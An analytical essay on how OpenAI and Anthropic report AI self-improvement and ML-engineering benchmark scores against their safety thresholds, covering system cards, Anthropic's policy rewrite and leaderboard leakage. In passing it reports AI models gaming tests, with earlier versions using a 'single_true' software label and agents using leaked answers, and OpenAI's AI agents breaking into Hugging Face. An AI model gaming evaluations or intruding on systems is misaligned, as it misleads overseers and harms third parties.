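On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released its flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. On the launch page, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI calls Sol its strongest model yet for accelerating AI research. It measures this with an "RSI Index", on which Sol scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The page also gives percentage scores on four tests of AI research work.

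| Test | What the model must do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix bugs from OpenAI's own past experiments | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| NanoGPT | Cut the training time of a small language model | 9.69 | 14.5 | 1.66 | 2.65 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw language model within five hours | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
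| RSI Index | Combined score | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

The 16.2 points are hard to interpret. Sol's four scores average 47.3 and GPT-5.5's average 30.2, so the index must either weight the tests unequally or include something else. The system card lists a fifth test, a revised MLE-bench, but the five can't count equally, because Luna would then need 105 per cent on it to reach its index score. The four tests also leave very different amounts of room for improvement. A NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the model saves. Sol's 9.69 per cent makes training about 1.1 times as fast, while the best human solution saves 72.38 per cent and makes it 3.6 times as fast.

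OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published the same day, uses the same four tests and concludes that none of the three models reaches the company's High threshold for self-improvement. Most of the commentary is about what the models still cannot do. Sol and Terra solve only some of the difficult debugging tasks, and on PostTrainBench Lite they "often collapse to a narrow set of strategies". The launch page's safety section covers the biology and cybersecurity thresholds but leaves out self-improvement. A customer who reads only that page learns that Sol speeds up OpenAI's research, but not that OpenAI judged it below High.

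OpenAI introduced this set of tests with the GPT-5.6 launch. The card explains that models had nearly saturated one older test and that another contained problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. Both are good reasons to replace a test, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on the new set to give readers a comparison. Still, the company had a new product index and a new safety suite on the same day, and outsiders had no record of scores on either over several releases.

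The index seems poorly designed for winning customers. OpenAI compares its models with Anthropic's and Google's elsewhere on the launch page, but the self-improvement table contains only OpenAI models because the index is internal. The table therefore doesn't help a company choose between Sol and Claude. An investor or researcher who wants to know how fast OpenAI is progressing might find it more interesting.

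In cybersecurity, by comparison, OpenAI had treated its models as above the High threshold since GPT-5.3-Codex, so another high score brought no new duties short of the Critical level. Sol solved 96.7 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI prints that figure in a comparison table on the launch page and cites it in the system card as a result above High.

OpenAI advertised the score even though Sol had not yet triggered the security requirements that come with a High rating in self-improvement. This counts against the simple idea that companies with AI R&D thresholds hide their AI R&D results. But the added burden may have been small. OpenAI's framework requires High-standard security at that rating, and Sol was already rated High in cybersecurity and biology. Most of the required controls were probably in place, which would leave the company little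 to gain by holding the score down.

### How Sol post-trained Luna

OpenAI claimed in its launch presentation that Sol had post-trained Luna on its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training configurations, choose suitable processors, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said in the presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that "the automated researcher is pretty close".

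Two days later Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, gave a more modest account. He said most of the configuration already existed because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, but he still called it "a huge deal".

The 81-page system card does not mention the Luna work, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in a footnote to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. This omission is harder to defend than the difference in tone over the index. OpenAI defines High by comparison with a mid-career research engineer, and two weeks of work by two staff researchers is closer to that definition than any score on a fixed test. On Liu's account the episode falls well short of High, so OpenAI could have described it in the card and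 explained why it fell short. Instead, customers heard about the most relevant evidence in a presentation, which is where safety readers had to find it.

### What research agents did with a whole project

Kirgis and colleagues also tested research agents, which helps to show how far the Luna job is from doing research. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data have drifted away from what a model for spreadsheet-like tables can handle. The answers were not yet public, so no model could have memorised them. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and credits for processors to write a paper of conference quality. The human researchers then graded the results.

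Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help, and the literature reviews impressed the researchers. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is a strong accept.

Most of the trouble came from poor judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and named many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims but kept the underlying experiments. Before seeing any results, twelve colleagues had given a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance of a weak accept or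 better, so the failure did not greatly surprise them.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" setting, in OpenAI's own scaffold, and found nearly all the same failures. Sol had adapted a training recipe for Luna but could not produce a publishable result from an open-ended project. These findings are compatible because the Luna job came with a recipe and a clear idea of success.

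The study is limited because it covers only two papers, the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. It also tests something harder than OpenAI's High level describes. Many good mid-career research engineers could not write a NeurIPS paper alone in six days, so the rejections are better evidence that agents fall short of full automation than that they fall short of High.

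### Anthropic's hiring exam

Anthropic gives applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making programs run faster on AI chips, a difficult take-home exam. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the company's November 2025 launch post, reports that the model scored higher on the exam than any human candidate ever had, within the same two-hour limit. According to a footnote, the model made several attempts in parallel and a selection method picked among them. The post also acknowledges that the exam does not test collaboration, communication or instincts that take years to develop.

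Tristan Hume, who designed the exam, later published its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Candidates get slow code for a simulated chip and rewrite it to run in as few clock cycles as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session, roughly equal to the best human result in two hours. With a setup for running parallel attempts, it reached 1,579 in the same time, about 12 per cent fewer. The headline claim that it beat every candidate therefore depended on a setup that no candidate had. The comparison also favoured the best human in one way, because that person had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

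The two accounts are harder to reconcile without the time limit. Anthropic states in a footnote that, with no limit, the model "matched the best-ever human candidate". Hume writes that the fastest human solution ever submitted is substantially better than anything Claude achieved, even with many hours of computing. Perhaps the footnote compares a model with unlimited time to a human with two hours. If so, it is accurate, but most readers would think the model had equalled the best human work.

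Hume's post is also a recruiting advertisement. Claude had beaten the exam, so Anthropic could no longer use it to select staff and released the original as an open challenge. Anthropic invites anyone who gets below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best performance at launch, to send in their code and a CV. It had used the same exam to help sell the model in November.

The safety tests cover much the same skill as the hiring exam. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 includes an AI R&D test called a "kernels task", a kernel being a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip. The model passed the threshold, an average speed-up of 100 times, and its best attempt reached 252 times. The company estimates that a person would need about eight hours to reach 200 times. The tests and the exam may have a common origin, since earlier cards included variants of the task called "multicore" and "vec",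 and exam candidates begin by spreading work over several cores and can go on to vector instructions.

At that time, a model crossed Anthropic's AI R&D threshold if it could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 fell short, and none of 18 heavy users on its technical staff thought the model could do that job, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with important caveats. The exam result and the ruling can both be right, because a two-hour optimisation problem with a single number to minimise leaves out most of what a junior researcher does over several weeks. Hume makes a similar point about Anthropic's own engineers, who now spend their time on hard debugging, system design and checking correctness.

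Anthropic takes some comfort in the card from the model having "just barely" reached its benchmark thresholds, but that phrase is too mild for what were mixed results. It describes the model's score of 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6 on a set of scaled-down research tasks, but not its result on the kernels task, or on another task where it sped up the training of a small language model 16.5 times against a threshold of 4. On a harder compiler-writing task, the model fell clearly short, passing 69 per cent of the tests when it needed 90.

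In other respects, the Opus 4.5 card narrowed the gap between what the two audiences were told. For its previous five cards, Anthropic had left the general capability results to its launch posts. The Opus 4.5 card included them, with more detail on test conditions and contamination. Anthropic reported that its attempts to remove a mathematics competition's questions from the training data had missed rephrased versions, and that the model once wrote down the correct answer after its reasoning had reached a different one. These findings are also relevant to customers comparing products.

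### An old safety test in a public essay

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, describes a test that the company runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. This is almost certainly the same language-model training test as in the Opus 4.5 card, because the task and the human estimate match closely.

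In November, Anthropic wrote that its tests of this kind were saturated or nearly so and no longer useful for ruling out the AI R&D threshold. Seven months later, the essay cited the test as evidence that Claude had gone "from super helpful to superhuman" at one part of research. The two claims are consistent, because the speed-up can keep rising after every new model has passed the threshold. But someone who read the essay and not the card would not know that the test had once been used to show Claude's limits.

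The essay contains larger numbers. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

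Fourfold output would not necessarily exceed Anthropic's current threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose the pace of progress grows with the square root of researchers' output while computing power stays fixed. Fourfold output would then exactly double the pace, and threefold output would raise it by a factor of 1.7. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, fourfold output would raise the pace by only about half. Readers therefore cannot tell from the essay's figures alone whether the company is above its threshold or some way below it.

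The label "open-ended" also needs care. Anthropic describes a project from April 2026 as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The project studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in about a week. It also says that humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Kirgis and colleagues list the same project among automatically verifiable tasks, because the agents were working towards a number that a program could check. Their label seems better for safety purposes, since the agents in their own study failed at the parts of research that aren't needed when there is such a number to work towards.

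### Medals without thresholds

If thresholds make developers more cautious about advertising ML engineering scores, groups without thresholds should advertise theirs more freely. The public leaderboard that Chan and colleagues keep for MLE-bench partly illustrates this. By April 2026 it had 20 entries besides the runs from the original paper, most of them from teams that build scaffolds around other companies' models. Safety frameworks place duties on the developer of a model, so a scaffold builder can raise the medal rate by any amount without having to report it.

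Scores have risen quickly. The top entry, Disarray, which combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, won medals in 77.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 17.1 per cent for the best of the original runs. LoongFlow came second with 62.7 per cent, and MLEvolve and PiEvolve tied for third with 61.3 per cent.

The top two entries both have a tick in a column headed "Known Leakage". Some competitions on MLE-bench contain files that give away the test answers. In one, an agent must predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, and the data include a field naming the person who gave the pizza. Chan and colleagues tick the column when entrants say that their agent used such leaks. A blank therefore means only that the entrants haven't reported using any, and those who disclose leaks look worse than those who conceal them.

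The known leaks could raise a score by at most 5.3 percentage points, because the leaderboard's list of faults includes only four competitions, out of 75, in which the data reveal answers. Even if Disarray won all four medals because of leaks, it would still lead by almost ten points. LoongFlow leads the next two entries by 1.33 points, or one competition, so leaked answers could easily account for its second place. Chan and colleagues have put off the repairs until a new version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating results already submitted.

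Outsiders can check some entries better than others. All 20 have grading reports, but the source code for 12 is private. One entry used 36 hours instead of the usual 24, and its developer did not disclose the model. We would expect companies with something to sell to make these choices, so a threshold isn't needed to explain them.

Developers also advertise their systems with AI-written papers that human reviewers accepted. One of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop at a 2025 conference, and a company called Intology reported that a major language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can easily submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. If each paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance, eight submissions will produce at least one acceptance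 90 per cent of the time. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 disclosed how many manuscripts they had submitted; without that number, their result would be weak evidence of the system's ability.

The contrast with the large developers is weaker than you would expect from the theory. OpenAI left its revised MLE-bench off the GPT-5.6 launch page, although the results are in the system card. Caution about thresholds could explain the omission, but so could the change in scoring. OpenAI now ranks each solution against a set of its own strong solutions, so customers can't compare the result with a rival's medal rate. The company also included four other AI R&D tests on the launch page, so it wasn't avoiding the subject.

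### Warnings as advertising

The essay on self-improvement came out on 4 June, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, put the company's value at almost $1 trillion. Investors can also take a warning that Claude may soon design its own successors as a sign that Claude is extraordinarily capable, which is why people suspect that such warnings are advertising.

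OpenAI is open to the same suspicion. Over one weekend in September 2026, it published figures on how AI speeds up its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of that acceleration. Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Two days later, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a business post, introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the Sunday of that weekend "RSI day at OpenAI" and suggested that RSI (recursive self-improvement) had become the company's new AGI (artificial general intelligence), the goal it had long used to describe its ambitions.

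In the companies' defence, their reports include facts an advertiser would leave out. OpenAI disclosed that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. It also wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents produce. Anthropic discounted its own code and productivity figures. Both companies have asked for measures that could restrict them.

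This reply is only partly convincing. Caveats make the remaining numbers more believable, which helps both honest and calculating companies. The requests also commit a company to less than they seem to. Anthropic's essay, as quoted in *Scientific American*, favours an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, which *Fortune*'s headline turned into a call for a global pause. Supporting an option requires no sacrifice from a company until somebody uses it. A warning is better evidence of a company's sincerity when it comes with a sacrifice that an insincere company would refuse to make, such as stopping work while a rival continues.

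If danger sold products, the boldest advertisement would be to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, but that would bring extra duties. In the simple model, a developer that reports being just under the threshold gets most of the commercial benefit with none of those duties. Shi says the automated researcher is "pretty close", and Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.5 card that models with very good scaffolding "may not be very far away" from its threshold. However, an honest developer whose models were approaching a threshold would write the same sentences, and models have been improving fast enough to make that explanation quite plausible.

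A developer's motive for publishing a claim matters less when outsiders can check it. Anthropic's figure of 52 times is either reproducible or not, whatever the company hoped to gain by publishing it. Motive matters more for a poll of the company's own employees, because readers have to trust the people who ran it.

### Do scores attract customers and staff?

The simple model assumes that each extra point of score has a commercial value, b. The launch pages show that companies believe this, at least for some tests. OpenAI filled its GPT-5.6 page with dozens of scores, and Friar's post goes straight to a list of areas in which Astra is state of the art. But sellers can be wrong about what persuades buyers, and none of these documents gives sales figures from before and after a score came out.

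The customers quoted on the launch pages mostly talk about their own tests. Oskar Schulz of Cursor, a coding tool, praised GPT-5.6's results on CursorBench. Fabian Hedin of Lovable, an app-building tool, reported about 25 per cent fewer steps and 15 per cent fewer stuck runs. Several of the testimonials for Opus 4.5 also refer to internal benchmarks. The model developers chose these quotations, so they are not a fair sample, but they suggest that large customers use public scores to decide which models to try and then rely on their own measurements.

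Price makes the effect of a score on customers harder to isolate. OpenAI claimed that Terra and Luna beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of professional work at around one-sixteenth of the cost. If customers then switched to OpenAI's models, nobody could say how much of the switching was due to the score rather than the price.

There is even less evidence for ML engineering tests. Teams presumably expect a return from the MLE-bench leaderboard, since they keep entering it at some expense and many keep their code private. But few ordinary customers need an agent that can win a Kaggle medal or speed up the training of a language model. They are more likely to care about scores on coding and office work, which they already pay people to do.

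The most detailed evidence on recruitment comes from Anthropic's exam. More than 1,000 candidates completed it and dozens joined the company, including some of its best engineers, who came straight from university. This shows that a good exam finds good people, but not that Claude's score attracted anyone, because Anthropic had been using the exam since early 2024 and found many of its first candidates through a Twitter post asking people to get in touch. The open challenge does use Claude's score to attract candidates, but Hume does not report how many people responded.

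So b is a guess, though it is probably small for ML engineering tests. A small b does not make the scores more trustworthy, because a developer that would lose few sales by reporting a lower score has less reason to report the true one.

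## What developers did when results neared a threshold

If ML engineering scores bring in few customers, a developer deciding what to report should care more about the expense of crossing a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models close to an AI R&D threshold since late 2025, so their decisions offer a rough test of this. Both have also declared crossings in other fields, where the extra duties were expensive.

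| Date | Company and model | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Treated as crossed |
| 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology | Treated as crossed |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | AI R&D-4 | Not crossed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4 | Not crossed; Anthropic removed the threshold the same month |
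| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | High, self-improvement | Not crossed |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | High, self-improvement | Not crossed |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Crossed |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High, self-improvement | Crossed |

### Anthropic's two research thresholds

Anthropic split the single AI R&D threshold in its original policy into two levels. AI R&D-4 was the junior-researcher threshold that it applied to Opus 4.5. AI R&D-5 was a speed-up in AI progress to twice the 2018–2024 pace.

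Anthropic's policy required much less at AI R&D-4 than at AI R&D-5. At AI R&D-4, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks from a misaligned model, which takes a lot of work but doesn't require a pause. AI R&D-5 called for safeguards that the company had not yet fully defined. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, wrote that people generally took them to include protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in the time available except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect was similar. Anthropic had called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, so many readers expected it to pause if necessary.

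With its automated tests nearly saturated, Anthropic relied on staff judgement to rule out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and partly on a survey of 16 staff to rule it out for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On 24 February it published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped AI R&D-4 and kept the AI R&D-5 definition as the only AI R&D threshold.

### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often could not show that a model was either safe or dangerous. Governments had done little about AI safety. And the highest levels required protections that one company could hardly provide alone, such as a standard of weight security that RAND considers "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected the option of defining the missing safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, because it considered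 this contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky also raised a separate issue, the honesty of the company's own assessments. He wrote that Anthropic knew that declaring it had crossed AI R&D-5, or CBRN-4 (a threshold for helping state weapons programmes), could be extremely damaging to the company, because the policy would then require it to pause or slow down alone. He saw little public benefit to offset the damage. He thought there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant ...", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it did not exist.

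Karnofsky's admission is unusually direct evidence that a threshold can push a developer towards low ratings. He was speaking for himself, and the admission is awkward for his employer, which makes it more believable. However, it also supported a change he had wanted for about a year. More importantly, he described pressure at AI R&D-5, while the difficult judgements about Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were about AI R&D-4, where much less was at stake. He described pressure on people's judgement and did not say that anyone had run weak tests or lowered a score.

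Anthropic removed a threshold in the same month that it admitted difficulty ruling it out for Opus 4.6, which looks bad. That difficulty cannot have prompted the change, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for it before either of those models came out. But the company did change its rules because it expected to cross a threshold, and it was fairly open about doing so. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He did not want to leave the change until the last possible moment, which he thought might come fairly soon. Anthropic also wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels.

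### What the rewrite changed

In the simple model, a developer could avoid the burden of crossing a threshold by raising it. Anthropic did this in part, by removing the lower of its two levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in which Williams and Freund compare versions of the policy, shows that the company also reduced the burden of crossing the higher level. They wrote it for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views are their own.

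Under version 3.0, if a model crosses the AI R&D threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that the company does not treat as binding. It must publish Risk Reports every three to six months whether or not a model has crossed any threshold. Declaring a crossing therefore adds almost no burden, so there are almost no scores at which Anthropic would benefit from hiding one. Karnofsky similarly argued that staff can more easily be honest about a risk when no conclusion will force the company into drastic action.

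Anthropic's revised policy no longer implies that the company will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. It turns a future commitment to RAND's security level 4, which is meant to stop state-level thieves, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also replaces the commitment to make an affirmative case with a recommendation that all developers provide a "strong argument." With AI R&D-4 gone, the policy has no formal threshold between a model that can replace a junior researcher and one that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's if they are more effective and cost about the same.

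Under Anthropic's old policy, the consequences of declaring that a model had crossed a threshold were less certain than they looked. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, and Karnofsky did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down much because of a policy like this. If he was right, the main consequence would probably have been public embarrassment as Anthropic explained why it was carrying on. Williams and Freund concluded that if Anthropic had kept its promise and then used the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk from everyone else's. Outsiders would have found that argument even harder to check than a judgement about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

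Outside review was another way to deal with biased judgement, but Version 3.0 took only a small step in that direction. It required outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to use such organisations would help to create them.

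Their view moved from rather negative to more positive as they studied the policy. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it will not honor, and they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the rewrite mainly as a matter of trust. He described it as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous, and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises.

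Both reactions seem reasonable, because the rewrite affects two parts of the simple model. It makes honest ratings easier by reducing the burden of crossing a threshold. But the main penalty for misreporting is loss of reputation, and when a company drops a demanding promise without losing much, its rivals have reason to think this penalty is small.

If the old duties discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, the company should now be readier to do so. This is hard to test because Anthropic removed the lower threshold at the same time. If it declares no crossing for a long time after February 2026, that could mean that the pressure against declaring one persists, or that no model has yet doubled the pace of AI progress.

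### OpenAI's new tests

OpenAI kept the same definition of its High threshold through the GPT-6 Astra release but changed the tests it used to assess models against it. With GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it dropped Monorepo-Bench, which models had nearly saturated, and OPQA, which included unsolvable problems. It used the new set of tests again for Astra.

OpenAI's decisions to drop Monorepo-Bench and OPQA together look more like ordinary maintenance than an attempt to avoid a threshold. A company that wanted to keep its ratings low might well have dropped Monorepo-Bench, where high scores were becoming awkward, but it would have kept OPQA, which made OpenAI's models look weaker than they were. Problems with no solution can have this effect. If 6 of a test's 20 problems have no solution, no model can score above 70 per cent, so no model will reach a threshold of 75 per cent, however capable it is.

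The changes to MLE-bench are more complicated. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems, including newer ones such as a 2025 challenge from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Unlike the original benchmark, it lets an agent submit up to three times and see its score on the hidden test data each time. This should raise scores, so a developer trying to hold them down would probably not have added it.

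Ranking solutions against OpenAI's own also makes scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI produces the reference solutions with a system that spends extra computing time on each problem, but tests the model without it. A solution that beats 30 out of 100 reference solutions gets a score of 30. If OpenAI later generated a stronger set, the same solution might beat only 10 of them, and its score would fall to 10 even though the model had not changed. OpenAI considers the revised benchmark more informative than the original but also closer to saturation, so it may not stay useful for long either.

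When a developer replaces a test, readers cannot compare models across the change unless some models take both versions. If one model scores 90 on the old test and its successor scores 50 on the new one, readers cannot tell which is better. If the first model then scores 40 on the new test, they can see that the successor did better on it. OpenAI made this kind of comparison possible by running both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the new debugging test. It still could not convert the old threshold directly, because a score of 80 per cent on Monorepo-Bench has no exact equivalent in bugs fixed. OpenAI therefore had to make a new judgement about what score on the debugging test would indicate High capability.

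OpenAI handled a similar change in biology more openly. It reported Astra's results on two tests for the Critical level a final time before retiring them, and described their flaws. In one test, the model had to find the only protein in each group of five that binds to a target, without being told how many did. Some earlier versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". Astra scored 0 per cent on this test and 11.27 per cent on the other, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, so OpenAI was not dropping them to hide high scores.

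### Astra's 32 bugs

In the text of the system card, OpenAI does not state the indicative threshold that Astra missed on the 41-bug debugging test. It usually does state the thresholds for biology tests. The indicative thresholds for High are 31 per cent on a test of virology troubleshooting, 54 per cent on a test of published laboratory protocols, 80 per cent on a test of practical knowledge and 36.4 per cent on a test of unpublished protocols. Each is based on the performance of human experts. Because these thresholds are stated, readers can see how far a model is from them, even if they disagree with the numbers.

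Readers can only work out a range for the debugging test's threshold. Astra fixed 32 bugs and was still below it, so if the threshold is a whole number of bugs, it is from 33 to 41. The test is so small that, if each bug is an independent trial, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, or between two and three bugs. Astra's result would therefore be well within the noise if the threshold were 33, but a clear miss if it were 40.

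Six of the 41 tasks also measure something slightly different, because they require the model to rediscover misbehaviour by AI models in real experiments without being told what to look for. OpenAI mentions no indicative threshold for the other four tests in the set. It describes Astra as strong at writing low-level code for AI chips and better than Sol at small-scale training, but without stated thresholds, a reader cannot tell whether Astra was below the threshold on one of the five tests or on all of them.

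Poor disclosure is a more likely explanation for OpenAI leaving the number out than Astra being close to it. The company again had little to gain from a low rating, because Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity had already led it to adopt stricter security. The simple model predicts honest reporting when the extra burden is so small. A High rating might have had other drawbacks, such as attention from regulators or the publicity of being one level below a mandatory halt, but these are speculative.

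### Crossings that cost something

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels". It could no longer confidently rule out that its models could help people build biological or chemical weapons, though it had not shown that they could. More than nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

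Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, but the work was extensive. The company built classifiers, smaller models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and had to run them cheaply inside its products. Staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who should get exemptions and persuaded partner companies to apply the same rules. For security, Anthropic concentrated on limiting how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 28 hours to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. Karnofsky was unsure whether the effort had been worthwhile and worried that it had drawn attention away from more ordinary kinds of security.

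OpenAI took a similar step in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security, and it has treated its leading models as High since then. Astra refused many of the questions on the test of practical knowledge and scored 63.33 per cent. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90 per cent, above the threshold of 80. A company trying to avoid its duties would have reported the lower score. By then, though, OpenAI had been paying for these safeguards for over a year, so another High rating added little to its costs.

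The safeguards also burden customers by blocking some harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the protected version of Astra refused 4.7 per cent of harmless biology requests, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity was probably the most burdensome of these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after only a few days of results the company initially concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused work, extended its monitoring, encrypted the saved versions of the model, and added alignment tests that the model had to pass before anyone could use it internally.

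OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although it could have cited some test results in support of a High rating. Working alone, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours against a version without some of the usual protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The results favoring High came from Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges.

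That choice restricted what OpenAI could sell. With its normal safeguards, Astra completes 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, a version for approved security teams, it completes 92 per cent. Most customers therefore cannot buy the skill that led to the rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with ordinary subscribers to follow "in the coming days", so the staged launch delayed sales very little. The testing was also cheap. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around the safeguards took 200,000 processor-hours, which at a hypothetical $2 an hour would cost $400,000. The paused work, the continuous monitoring and the lost security business probably cost more.

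OpenAI had reasons besides caution to declare that Astra had crossed the threshold. Earlier that summer, the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Astra was not involved, but the break-in made a low rating riskier for OpenAI, because another incident after a reassuring rating would have been disastrous for the company. OpenAI had also begun to tighten its controls because of the break-in, so the Critical rating caused only some of the later expense. A frightening rating can also be good publicity for a product aimed at security teams, but publicity alone wouldn't explain why the company paused its own work.

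OpenAI also assessed Astra's cybersecurity ability more thoroughly than its capacity for self-improvement. For the browser and operating-system attacks, OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting with up to 64 helper agents, for many hours and under expert supervision. The self-improvement section of the same card has only the five automated tests, one of which limited Astra to five hours and a single graphics processor. This may be because a successful break-in is much easier to recognise than good research. But if Astra needs days of work and many agents to show its full research ability, those tests would have missed some of it.

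### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

On 17 November 2026, 75 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below that level. Both models are also rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology.

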